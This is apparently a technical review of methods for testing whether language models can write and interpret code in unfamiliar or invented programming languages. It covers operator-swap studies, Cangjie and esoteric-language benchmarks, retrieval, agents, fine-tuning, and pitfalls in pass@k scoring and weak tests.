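*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed many symbols at once and asked models to act as the interpreter. The models received a program in a small version of the C language, along with the language's complete rules in formal notation, and had to predict the final value of every variable. In one version, operators swapped meanings, so that plus meant minus and "less than" meant "greater than", for example. In another, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords. The percentages below are for 162 short programs that people had adapted from coding problems.

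| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 89% | 59% | 2% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Swapping plus and minus is formally a renaming, like using the Caucasian Albanian letters. In both cases, a model could change the symbols back and run the program as usual. But a plus sign, unlike an ancient letter, already has a strong meaning for the model. For most of these models, that old meaning was a much bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar symbol.

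Misreading the formal notation is an unlikely explanation, because most of the models matched rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test. But the style of the rules did affect some models' scores. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations, one of which breaks each calculation into much smaller steps. The table gives the scores for the small-step rules. On swapped meanings, QwQ scored 7% with the small-step rules and 71% with the coarser ones, so testing with only one notation could give a very different picture of the model than testing with the other.

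The paper's title describes most of the eleven models tested, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs. That model dates from 2025 and is far behind the current frontier, so today's best models may no longer fail this test.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order with an easier task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. The model only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error, and to name the rule it broke. On the short programs, the median loss was 19 percentage points with swapped meanings and 32 with new symbols.

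The choice of errors probably explains much of this. A sixth of the programs were valid, and the rest were divided equally among five errors: dividing by zero, taking a remainder by zero, using an undeclared variable, putting "break" outside a loop, and putting "continue" outside a loop. The swap exchanged the division and multiplication signs but left the remainder sign, "break" and "continue" unchanged. A model that ignored the swap could therefore miss the divisions by zero and still get about five-sixths of the answers right, or 83%, and no model scored above 81%. Marinov and colleagues do report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap. The new symbols replaced "break", "continue" and both arithmetic signs, so they affected four of the five errors.

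One of the strongest models, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, fits this reading well. With the coarser rules, it scored 99% with the usual symbols, 98% with new ones and 77% with swapped ones. The drop with swapped symbols is about what it would have been if the model had ignored the swap. A score can show whether a model followed an altered rule only if the rule affects most of the answers.

Wrong answers can provide more direct evidence of habit. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) made small changes to Python programs, such as turning a plus into a minus, and asked models to predict the output. They counted how often a model gave the original program's output instead, which they called "reversion". On common list functions such as sorting and searching, the older models reverted often. The newest models tested,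 QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, made almost no mistakes of any kind.

Yang and colleagues changed the program but not the language, and QwQ and o3-mini handled the change easily. Both models scored much lower when Thimmaiah and colleagues changed what the operators meant. The two studies used different programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an unfamiliar program in a familiar language is easier for models than a language whose operators have new meanings.

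If the new language shares Python's syntax, a researcher could easily measure reversion to Python by running each failed program under Python's rules. If a program passes, the model probably followed Python's rules out of habit, while a program that fails in both languages has some other fault.

Most of these experiments test whether a model can predict what a program does, which is a different skill from writing one. A model that writes the program can often avoid the altered rule, as the original even-numbers program did. Wu and colleagues tested both skills. On the cases that depend on the rule, altering it reduced GPT-4's accuracy at predicting outputs from 73.5% to 24.8%, a somewhat larger drop than in its accuracy at writing programs.

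### Unusual languages and random ones

Real languages seldom differ from Python in only one way. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tests models on Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815, which appear rarely or never in training data. Pyth, for example, uses single-character commands to make programs as short as possible. Given documentation and a few examples, the models wrote some correct programs but did far worse than similar models do in common languages.

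The researchers then had models generate solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. With solutions from the model DeepSeek, accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.67% to 30.82% on the EsoEval problem set. In Minipy, the same method raised the score on HumanEval from 51% to 65%.

These results show that a few good examples can make a distant language noticeably easier. The two pairs of scores come from different problems, so they don't establish that Minipy is closer to known languages than Pyth is. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning the language, because a model may have copied the method of a similar solution as well as its syntax. The examples for Pyth were solutions to EsoEval problems, and the researchers report that adding just a few "analogous problems" to the prompt can greatly improve accuracy.

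In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) removed the designer's preferences by drawing languages at random. They also kept the languages as simple as they could, so that a model's failure would be hard to blame on difficulty.

These are formal languages, which are sets of strings, rather than programming languages. Each has a three-letter alphabet and a tiny machine that accepts or rejects strings. One of the prompts describes such a machine as a house, where each letter is a portal from one room to another and each room has red or green walls. The machine starts in one room, follows the letters of the string, and accepts or rejects it according to the colour of the room where it ends up. Gupta and colleagues used houses with three rooms, because with only two the colour reveals which room the machine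 is in.

In one of the two tasks, the model sees a sequence of 30 letters, with a 1 or 0 after each of the first 29 to show whether the machine accepts the string so far. It has to supply the last digit. If the hidden rule is "an even number of a's", the sequence a, b, a gets the digits 0, 0, 1. In the other task, the model sees 30 strings that the machine accepts and has to complete a new one.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-gram predictors, an old and crude way of modelling language. These predictors look for earlier places where the last few symbols appeared and copy what came next. All the models they tested, including o3-mini and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, did worse than the n-gram predictors.

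That result is striking for such a small puzzle, but it has limited relevance to programming. In the main experiments, the model had to infer the rule from examples without being told what kind of rule to look for, whereas a model in a held-out-language test usually has a manual. Drawing languages at random prevents a bias towards the kinds of rules that people like to write about, but it does not guarantee that a language is new. There are only 78,786 machines of this size, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some of the languages appear in training data.

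### Odd symbols and longer programs

Making a language less like Python tends to change two other things, and either can lower the score even if the model handles the new rules well.

Using rare characters in a new language affects tokenisation, the way a model's software cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. A common word is usually a single piece, or token, while a rare character may take several. With Caucasian Albanian letters, each symbol was split into several tokens, and the median short program in Thimmaiah and colleagues' test grew from 81 tokens to 142.

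Thimmaiah and colleagues checked whether tokenisation caused the drop by repeating the test with symbols that each take up one token. Under the small-step rules, GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step, scored 19.3% with these symbols and 21.8% with the ancient letters. Under the coarser rules, it scored 16.9% and 18.1%. Tokenisation was evidently not the main problem. However, they tested only one model this way, and its scores with the ancient letters were lower than the 27% and 38% in their main results for what should be the same conditions.

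A drawback of single-token symbols is that the model may already associate them with other meanings, since a symbol usually has its own token because it is common. For instance, the star that Marinov and colleagues used for addition resembles the asterisk that means multiplication in most programming languages. Trying several sets of symbols and reporting the range of scores would be safer than relying on one set.

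Length is the more serious of the two side effects. The even-numbers program grew from five lines to ten when the invented language lost two features, and in a language as sparse as Brainfuck the growth can be far greater. Each extra line is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each line right 99% of the time in any language, and its mistakes are independent. It will get a 10-line program right about 90% of the time and a 50-line program about 61% of the time. If a task takes 10 lines in Python and 50 in the new language, the transfer gap will be about 30 percentage points, even though the model is equally accurate per line in both.

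Thimmaiah and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs, with a median of 19 lines, and on randomly generated ones, with a median of 794. With the usual meanings and the small-step rules, its accuracy fell from 99% on the short programs to 69% on the long ones, even though the language was the same. The random programs also have more deeply nested loops and conditions, so length may not explain the whole drop.

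Changes from a known language can also lower scores more on long programs than on short ones. Swapping the operators lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by one percentage point on the short programs and by 30 points, from 69% to 39%, on the long ones. A long program contains many operators, and reading just one with its old meaning can make the result wrong. Testing only the short programs would have suggested that the swap made little difference to this model.

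### Varying distance and difficulty separately

Because a distant language often makes problems harder, a researcher who compares Python with a single distant language cannot tell which of the two lowered the score. Suppose a model got these results on easy and hard problems (the numbers are invented):

| Language | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 95% | 70% |
| Python with renamed keywords | 94% | 68% |
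| Stack language | 85% | 20% |

The transfer gap for the stack language is 10 percentage points on the easy problems and 50 on the hard ones, so no single number describes it. A researcher who tested the model in the renamed language on the hard problems and in the stack language on the easy ones would get scores of 68% and 85%, and might wrongly conclude that the stack language was closer to Python.

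The remedy is to run the same problems, at several levels of difficulty, in every language. It also helps to build the languages as a series, each with one more change than the last, so that researchers can trace a sudden fall in the score to a particular change. The *CFLBENCH* languages, which differ in control flow, partly follow this design.

The same problems may be harder in one language than in another. Wu and colleagues point out that in their arithmetic test, base 11 might be harder than base 10 because it has one more digit to learn, but base 9 might also be harder because its sums have more digits on average. They doubt that an objective measure of difficulty always exists.

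A partial answer for programming is to compare the new language with a familiar one that takes about as much work. The researcher could write reference solutions in the stack language, count their steps, and then strip features from Python until its solutions take about as many steps. If the model scores 20% on the hard problems in the stack language and 25% in the stripped-down Python, most of the 50-point gap between ordinary Python and the stack language comes from the extra work. If it scores 65% in the stripped-down Python, most of the gap comes from the unfamiliar way of computing.

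## What the model is taught about the language

A researcher can teach a model an unfamiliar language by supplying rules, worked examples, searchable documents or thousands of solved problems. Each method requires a different skill from the model, and each can reveal part of the answer.

### Grammars, manuals and source code

A grammar defines which programs are valid. Part of one for the stack language described above might look like this, where the vertical bar means "or":

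```
program = word | word program
word    = number | "dup" | "drop" | "mod" | "+" | "print"
```

These lines show that "dup" is a word of the language, but not what it does. The model has to guess that from the name, or from Forth, which has the same word. A grammar on its own therefore tests whether the model can follow the syntax, while familiar names reveal much of the semantics. If the designer had called the word "blick", the model would have had no basis for guessing its meaning.

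A model may not follow a grammar it has been given. *NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) gave models a grammar and a few pairs of inputs and outputs, and asked for a program that would turn each input into its output. For string tasks, such as reducing a name to its initials, even a strong model used familiar functions like "split" and "upper" that were not in the grammar. When asked again, it mostly made the same mistakes.

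On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the models' own programs solved 13% of the tasks. Hinnerichs and colleagues then used those programs to guide a search that builds only grammatical programs, and this search solved 40%. The models' failed attempts evidently contained a lot of useful material. The search could also try far more candidates than the models did, so grammar mistakes explain only part of the difference.

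A prose manual adds the meaning, for example "dup copies the top item of the stack." The model has to find the rules it needs, combine them, and follow them even where they conflict with patterns it learned in training. *ISA-Bench* (2026) gives models written references for five instruction sets, which list the basic operations a machine can carry out. A model whose program fails gets feedback and up to four more attempts, so the final score reflects debugging as well as reading. The first-attempt score is a better measure of reading alone.

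The sample programs in a manual can contain answers to the test problems. If the chapter on loops includes a factorial program and a test problem requires one, the model only has to copy it. A remark such as "this works like Python's for" helps less obviously, because the model can reuse a rule it learned from Python instead of learning a new one.

The interpreter's source code is the most exact description of a language. In an interpreter written in Python, the code for "dup" might be "stack.append(stack[-1])". The model has to work out from this code what programs in the new language will do, so the test depends partly on how well the model reads Python.

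Source code can also settle questions that a manual leaves open or gets wrong. Suppose the manual for the language that counts from 1 says that xs[0] is an error, but the interpreter subtracts 1 from the index and uses the result to look up an item in a Python list. Then xs[0] returns the last item, because Python treats position −1 as the end of the list. A model that relies on the manual will predict a different result from one that relies on the code.

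The drawback of showing the model an interpreter is that the interpreter's code gives a Python equivalent for each construct, which makes translation easier. A complete interpreter also may not be enough on its own. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues put PyLang's in the prompt and found that adding a few snippets of PyLang code still helped considerably.

### Worked examples

A worked example pairs a problem with a program that solves it. It shows "dup" in use, usually without an explanation, so the model has to imitate the pattern or infer the rule behind it. Imitation is enough when the new problem needs the same constructs in roughly the same arrangement. Other problems require the rule, and a handful of examples usually fits several possible rules. If every example uses "dup" on a number, the examples don't show whether it also works on a list.

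A model can learn a language's rules by running small programs and seeing what happens. Rustagi and colleagues set two kinds of task in each of their 19 invented languages. "Passive" tasks can be solved by generalising from the examples, while "active" tasks are designed to reward such experiments. GPT 5.2 solved 94.7% of the passive tasks and 60.5% of the active ones. Claude Opus 4.5 also solved 94.7% of the passive tasks, but only 42.1% of the active ones. Rustagi and colleagues conclude that learning semantics through interaction is a separate bottleneck. Confirming this would mean checking that the active tasks are no harder than the passive ones once a model knows the rules.

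Examples in the prompt can show a model how to solve the test problem as well as how to write the language. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota collected Gleam and MoonBit functions from GitHub and added the five most similar ones to the prompt for each test problem. To prevent leaks, they removed every file containing a function with the same name as a test function, and checked by hand any file that shared a run of eight tokens with a test problem. These checks catch copies but not a differently worded function that uses the same method, and choosing examples by similarity makes such a function more likely to end up in the prompt. Using the same examples for every problem would avoid this.

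These examples reduced syntax errors by about 15%, compared with 9% for passages from the official documentation. But the benefit depends on the language. In the esoteric languages that Sharma and Chopra tested, examples added only 0.8 percentage points.

Researchers have also compared rules and examples in human languages. Tanzer and colleagues reported that a model could translate between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no written material online, after receiving a 500-page grammar book in its prompt. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the book's translated examples and its explanations separately. When translating into English, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 34.7 out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation with the examples alone, 27.5 with the explanations alone and 34.4 with the whole book. The examples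 made up less than a fifth of the text. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book had a small advantage, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to its extra vocabulary.

Even so, examples may not always beat rules in programming. A linguist's grammar is written to describe a language for other linguists, whereas a programming manual is written to teach people how to use one. A translation can also be partly right, while a program with one misplaced symbol may not run.

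### Documentation the model can search

Full documentation may be too long for a prompt, so a researcher can let the model search it instead. In the simplest version, called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds a few relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model needs to work out what to look for, which is difficult when it doesn't know the language's terms. The result also depends on the search software. If the model can search the web, it may find a solution to the test problem.

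Two research teams have studied this with Cangjie, a language that Huawei released in 2024 for its HarmonyOS operating system. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CangjieBench, which has 248 tasks, 164 on writing a function and 84 on writing a class (a group of functions that share data). *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) presents the similarly named Cangjie-bench, which has 155 problems on writing a new program, 165 on translating from Java and 32 on repairing code. Both teams adapted problems from HumanEval, but they used different versions of Cangjie and different models, so their scores are not directly comparable.

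Cangjie is scarce in training data but not absent from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the program-writing problems in Cangjie-bench without any documentation, which would be very hard to explain if it had never seen the language.

Cheng and colleagues translated their tasks by hand and tested models without help and with four kinds of help. The syntax reference is a summary of 2,146 tokens, covering 20 topics from variables to sorting. For retrieval, a keyword search supplied three passages from the official documentation or three pieces of public Cangjie code. The agents could read the documentation, run the compiler and revise their work. These are the percentages of the 248 tasks that three of the models solved from a description in English:

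| Help given | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| Retrieved documentation | 26.2% | 23.8% | 14.1% |
| Retrieved code | 33.9% | 23.0% | 16.5% |
| Syntax reference | 50.4% | 40.7% | 33.9% |
| Agent (best result for each model) | 66.9% | 31.9% | 21.4% |

The short reference beat both kinds of retrieval, apparently because it covered the constructs that almost every program needs. Across all six models, 84% of the failures without help came from using another language's syntax, such as Python's "for i in range(n)". This fell to 30% with the reference, but only to 61% with retrieved documentation. In one failure, the task required taking the beginning of a string, but the search returned a page about lists, and the model called a "substring" function that Cangjie doesn't have. A better search might have narrowed the gap, so the result is stronger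 evidence against this form of retrieval than against documentation in general.

Giving a model the algorithm did not always help either. When GPT-5 had both the syntax reference and a correct Python solution to translate, its score on the function tasks fell from 64.0% to 44.5%. Nearly all of the drop came from programs that no longer compiled, which suggests the Python solution made the model revert to Python's syntax. The GPT-5 agent could correct such mistakes, and a Python solution raised its overall score across all 248 tasks from 66.9% to 77.0%.

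Agents also get more chances to be right, which is easy to mistake for learning. Kimi-K2 used about as many tokens to write ten separate answers with the syntax reference as it did in one agent run. At least one of the ten answers was correct on 84% of the function tasks, while the agent solved 39%. The 84% is a pass@10 score and therefore a best case, but the comparison still shows that researchers should count attempts before attributing an agent's score to what it learned from the documentation.

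### An agent that learns Cangjie as it works

Shen and colleagues built an agent for learning an unfamiliar language while solving a problem. Their ILA-agent (for "inference-time language acquisition") leaves the model's weights unchanged and provides six tools. Two let the model browse the documentation by chapter, one searches by meaning instead of exact words, and one looks up a data type. A fifth runs code, and the last submits a complete program and checks it against public tests. The agent has 15 turns, and separate private tests determine the score.

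In one published run, for example, the problem required splitting a string and converting the pieces to integers, so the agent first searched for how to do each in Cangjie. It requested a page that did not exist, then browsed the table of contents and found the right one. It tested the conversion separately before writing the whole function. The first version of the function failed because it mishandled how Cangjie represents a value that may be missing, and the next failed because it lacked an import statement. The agent looked up both problems and submitted a correct program on the twelfth turn.

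The baselines were the model without help, a single round of retrieval, and retrieval in up to five rounds with new queries each time. On the 155 program-writing problems, *Bridging the Knowledge Void* gives these scores:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3% | 8% | 45% |
| One round of retrieval | 40% | 46% | 59% |
| Up to five rounds | 47% | 53% | 66% |
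| ILA-agent | 63% | 74% | 82% |

When Shen and colleagues removed the tools for running and submitting code, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 74% to 54%, about the same as with repeated retrieval. Most of the agent's advantage for that model therefore depended on feedback. Some of that feedback is about the problem rather than the language, since a failed public test can reveal a mistake in the algorithm. Running the same agent on the same problems in Python would show how much feedback helps when the language is familiar.

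The comparison with fine-tuning is much weaker. A model fine-tuned to write Cangjie scored 35%, and Shen and colleagues conclude that learning during the task is more effective than fine-tuning when data is this scarce. But that model has only 6.7 billion parameters and started out far less capable than the three in the table. On translation from Java, a fine-tuned model of similar size scored 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2 with ILA-agent scored only slightly higher, at 64%, and all three large models scored below 61% with repeated retrieval. A fair test would fine-tune the same model that runs the agent.

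The repair problems show that a model can learn about the language from the task itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 56% of them without help, compared with 3% of the program-writing problems. Each repair problem includes a nearly correct Cangjie program, so the model can see valid syntax and may need to change only one line.

### Fine-tuning on many solutions

In fine-tuning, the model usually trains on pairs of problems and solutions, so nobody has to state the rule for "dup". After enough programs, the model's weights reflect where the word tends to appear and what tends to follow it. This mainly tests the model's ability to learn statistical patterns. Because the model has now trained on the language, the experiment measures how much it gains from a known amount of practice rather than how well it generalises to an unseen language.

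If the practice problems resemble the test problems, the model gets better at solving that kind of problem as well as at using the language, and a near-duplicate of a test problem gives it the answer. Training a second copy of the model on the same problems in Python, as Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues did for PyLang, helps separate improvement at the problems from learning the language. Fine-tuning can have a very large effect, as it did for FORM.

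Giagnorio and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of teaching methods, because they applied several to versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. These are its pass@1 scores on 227 hard problems in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*:

| Teaching | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| Five similar functions | 1.3% | 5.8% |
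| Fine-tuning on functions with descriptions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining on code and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pretraining plus instruction skills | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Further pretraining means continuing the model's original training, here on whole files and manuals. It did much better than fine-tuning, but it also used far more text, because fine-tuning needs code paired with descriptions and most of the public code has none. For Gleam, the pretraining set had 28.3 million tokens and the fine-tuning set had 3.6 million. The table therefore cannot show which method would do better with the same amount of text.

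The last row is the most surprising. The team had to do the further pretraining on the base model, which its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions. They then calculated how the developer's instruction training had changed the weights, and added that change to the model that had learned Gleam. This doubled the model's score without teaching it anything more about Gleam, so many of its earlier failures must have had some cause other than not knowing the language.

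Fine-tuning can also use material other than solutions. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) trains models on the text of a rule or program, then tests whether they can carry it out when the prompt gives only its name. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own programs and training makes those that pass the tests more likely. Because the model learns from the test results, researchers must keep the final problems out of training even if the model is never shown a solution.

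### Score against amount of teaching

The amount of teaching affects the score so much that a single score is weak evidence of how well a model learns. Testers learn more by giving the model increasing amounts of the same material and recording its score each time. The table below shows invented results for two imaginary models that both solve 90% of the problems in Python.

| Teaching | Model A | Model B |
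|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Manual | 55% | 10% |
| Manual and 5 solved problems | 60% | 20% |
| Manual and 50 solved problems | 63% | 45% |
| Manual and 500 solved problems | 65% | 65% |
| Manual and 5,000 solved problems | 66% | 82% |

The two models tie when given 500 solved problems, so testing only at that point would miss the difference in how they learn. The full curves show that Model A learned most of what it could use from the manual, while Model B needed hundreds of examples. Model A's results are therefore better evidence that a model can apply its programming skill to new rules. Model B may be doing the same thing more slowly, or it may be learning the new language's patterns much as it learned Python's.

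The score at the start of the curve, with no teaching, helps show whether a model has already seen the language, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Cangjie. At the other end, Model A gained only one point from 4,500 more examples and was still 24 points below its Python score. More examples would probably not close that gap, so the researcher should look for another cause, such as longer programs or missing features.

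To measure how the score changes with the number of examples, the researcher should keep the manual and test problems the same and build each set of examples by adding to the previous one. Tests with small sets should be repeated with different examples, because one lucky choice out of five can change the score a lot. Thousands of examples may not fit in a prompt, and switching to fine-tuning at that point would change the method as well as the number of examples. Running both methods with the same 50 or 500 examples would show how much of any jump in the score comes from the switch.

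## Choosing the problems and scoring the answers

A test in a newly invented language can still use problems that models have already seen. The PyLang test takes 251 of its 352 problems from Codeforces and the other 101 from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Solutions to both are easy to find online. HumanEval's problems were new in 2021 but now carry the same risk. Yang and colleagues cite two later studies that found many HumanEval and MBPP solutions, or similar code, in models' training data.

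If a model remembers a Python solution to a problem, it only has to translate that solution into the new language. This still tests whether the model has some grasp of the language, but not whether it can work out how to solve the problem.

Remembering solutions to old problems usually raises a model's score, although GPT-5 wrote worse Cangjie when it had a Python solution to translate. A good result on old problems is therefore more doubtful than a bad one. In Sharma and Chopra's test, the best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% of them in any of the esoteric languages. Any solutions the models remembered were not enough for them to solve most of the problems in languages such as Brainfuck.

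### New problems

If the problems are new, the model has to find a method as well as express it in the unfamiliar language. Rewording existing problems is not enough, because a model can recognise a standard sorting exercise even when it is set in a different story.

Choosing recent problems is not always enough either. Yang and colleagues asked models to predict the output of contest solutions written before and after the models' training cutoffs. Older models did noticeably worse on the later solutions, while the newest, from early 2025, did about equally well on both. The newest models may generalise better, but Yang and colleagues also suspect that people keep writing the same patterns, so a problem from after the cutoff may still resemble the training data.

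Researchers generated programs at random from a small set of list operations to get further from familiar patterns. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, a model from 2023, correctly predicted 91.7% of outputs for common list functions and 45.8% for the random programs. o3-mini scored 100% and 98.7%. A researcher could turn random programs into writing problems by describing in English what each one does, though some of the descriptions would be clumsy. The new problems may also be harder than the old ones. Researchers could check this by having human programmers solve both sets, since they are unlikely to have memorised either.

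### Problems that need the language's own features

Researchers who reuse Python problems tend to remove the ones that don't suit other languages. When Giagnorio and colleagues translated HumanEval and MBPP into Gleam and MoonBit for *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, they excluded 6 of 161 HumanEval problems and 27 of 399 MBPP problems as too specific to Python. This makes the comparison between languages fairer, but the remaining problems work in much the same way across languages, so they are the easiest to solve by translating from a language the model already knows.

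Reused problems can be unrepresentative in less visible ways too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model handles larger ones.

A researcher can instead write problems whose natural solution depends on something peculiar to the new language. Suppose that every variable remembers its previous value, and that "n~" means the value n had before the last change. The problem is to count how often a number in a sequence is larger than the one before it. The central line could be:

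```
if n > n~: rises = rises + 1
```

Python has no equivalent of "n~", so a Python program would need another variable to hold the previous number. A memorised solution would not contain "n~", so a model that uses it correctly has learned something from the manual.

However, the model can still pass by translating the longer Python version, so the researcher has to count how many solutions use the feature, or set a length limit that rules out the longer version. These problems test whether the model has learned the language's own way of doing things. They are unsuitable for measuring a transfer gap because they are easier in the new language than in Python, so a separate set of ordinary problems is better for that comparison.

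### Tasks other than writing a program

Some tasks supply the algorithm, so a memorised solution is less useful. Predicting a program's output, for instance, requires knowledge of what each instruction does, but doesn't require the model to invent an algorithm or write valid code. A correct prediction is therefore fairly direct evidence that the model can apply the language's semantics.

The model can still guess the output by recognising what the program is for, such as giving a sorted list when the code looks like a sort. This may explain why, when Yang and colleagues tested models on slightly altered list functions, DeepSeek-Coder 33B gave the original function's output 54% of the time and GPT-4o 16% of the time. They left true-or-false outputs out of this count because any wrong answer there would match the original program. Small changes like these would be just as useful in a held-out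 language.

A bug-finding problem tests whether a model can apply the new rules only if the bug depends on them. In the language that counts from 1, a loop over "range(len(xs))" is a mistake, but the same line is correct in Python, so a model that identifies it has applied the new rule. If the bug is a plus sign where there should be a minus, a good Python programmer could find it without the manual. A model can also find the bug by guessing, since a random choice of line in a ten-line program is right 10% of the time.

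Giving every model a Python solution to translate provides the algorithm, whether or not the model remembers one, so the task tests only whether it can express that algorithm in the new language. Without documentation, Kimi-K2 solved 16.9% of the *CangjieBench* tasks by translating from Python, barely more than the 15.3% it solved from English descriptions. An unaided model's main problem in Cangjie is syntax, and a Python solution does not help with that.

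*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* also tests whether models can identify the language a program is written in. This mainly tests recognition, and a model could identify a language it had never seen only if the prompt described it.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

A program that parses may still be wrong. After fine-tuning on PyLang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues' largest model made syntax errors on 2.5% of the problems but solved 47.2% of them. Parse rates are also hard to compare across languages. A Brainfuck interpreter ignores every character except the eight commands, and the only syntax rule is that square brackets must match, so most English sentences are valid Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra report that 15% to 20% of GPT-5.4's failures in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were syntax errors, compared with 70% to 100% in their three rarest languages. They attribute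 the difference to how much of each language the model had seen, but for Brainfuck, having only one syntax rule could explain much of it.

A correct program can fail because of its output format. Sharma and Chopra compare outputs byte for byte, so an answer with an extra word or space is marked wrong. In the PyLang test, adding an instruction to use "print" for output cut Claude Sonnet 4's score from 46.6% to 22.2%. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues think the model then printed too much. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skills separately, which here could mean asking for a program that prints a given line and nothing else.

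Partial credit reduces the effect of such failures but distorts scores in other ways. A program that always prints the same answer can earn points, as in the yes-or-no case. A researcher can measure this by finding the best constant answer for each problem and reporting its score beside the model's. A pooled test pass rate also gives more weight to problems with more tests, and it can rank models differently than the share of problems solved does. On the Codeforces problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.8% of the problems and passed 38.5% of the tests, while a fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved 32.7% and passed 42.3%.

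*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against a worse error, which is using the number of tests in the pass@k formula instead of the number of attempts. If one program passes five of its six tests, the formula with n = 6, c = 5 and k = 2 gives 100%, although the program is wrong.

A program that passes every test may still be wrong if the tests are weak. PyLang has 771 tests for its 352 problems, or just over two per problem. If each answer is "yes" or "no", a program that guesses at random passes two tests a quarter of the time and six tests one time in 64.

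Tests may also miss the mistake that the new language was supposed to provoke. In the even-numbers problem, for example, a model using the language that counts from 1 might start the loop at 1 but not extend the end, writing "range(1, len(xs))", which skips the last item. For the list 3, 4, 8, 5, the program still prints the correct answer of 12, because the skipped item is odd. Software engineers look for such gaps with mutation testing, in which they make small changes to a working program and see whether any test fails. For a held-out language, the changes should include whatever a Python programmer would write out of habit.

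Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, measured how often examples fail to single out a correct program. Their fine-tuned model saw example inputs and outputs, generated many programs, discarded those that didn't fit the examples and picked one of the rest at random. On text-editing problems, the model generated a correct program 88% of the time, but the one it picked was correct only 82% of the time. When it generated a correct program but picked a wrong one, the wrong program also fitted all the examples.

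### What many attempts do to a score

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any problem in one attempt. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. The model therefore scores 1% at pass@1 and about 63% at pass@100.

This calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) instead gives each problem its own chance of success, which can change the result a great deal:

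| How the model's 1% average arises | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance on every problem | 1% | 63% |
| A 10% chance on one problem in ten, none on the rest | 1% | 10% |
| Certain success on one problem in a hundred, none on the rest | 1% | 1% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that pass@k falls below the simple formula when attempts tend to succeed or fail together. For example, GPT-5.4 solved 5.0% of Sharma and Chopra's problems in Befunge-98 with one attempt. If every problem had a 5% chance of being solved on each attempt, eight attempts would have solved about 34%, but they solved only 8.8%. The model could do a few of the easy problems and none of the others.

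A large k can also hide a transfer gap. If a model's chance of success is 20% on every problem in Python and 5% in the held-out language, the gap is 15 percentage points at pass@1 but less than 1 point at pass@100, where the scores are almost 100% and 99.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting scores for a range of k, because training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its score at large k.

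We can judge whether a success after many attempts was luck by comparing the model's success rate with that of a simpler method. If a language has 20 symbols and the solution is ten symbols long, typing at random would produce it about once in ten trillion attempts. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts does far better than that. But if the prompt contains a similar program, the model can start from that program instead of guessing every symbol.

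The fairer comparison is with a baseline that copies the examples in the prompt and makes small edits. Such a baseline could solve Levine and colleagues' decoder problem, which talkie solved by changing a plus sign to a minus. The encoding formula in the prompt has four arithmetic operators. Replacing one of them with another of Python's five common operators (plus, minus, times, divide and remainder) gives 16 possible programs, one of which is the correct decoder. A script with no method for inverting functions could try all 16 and still have 84 of its 100 attempts left.

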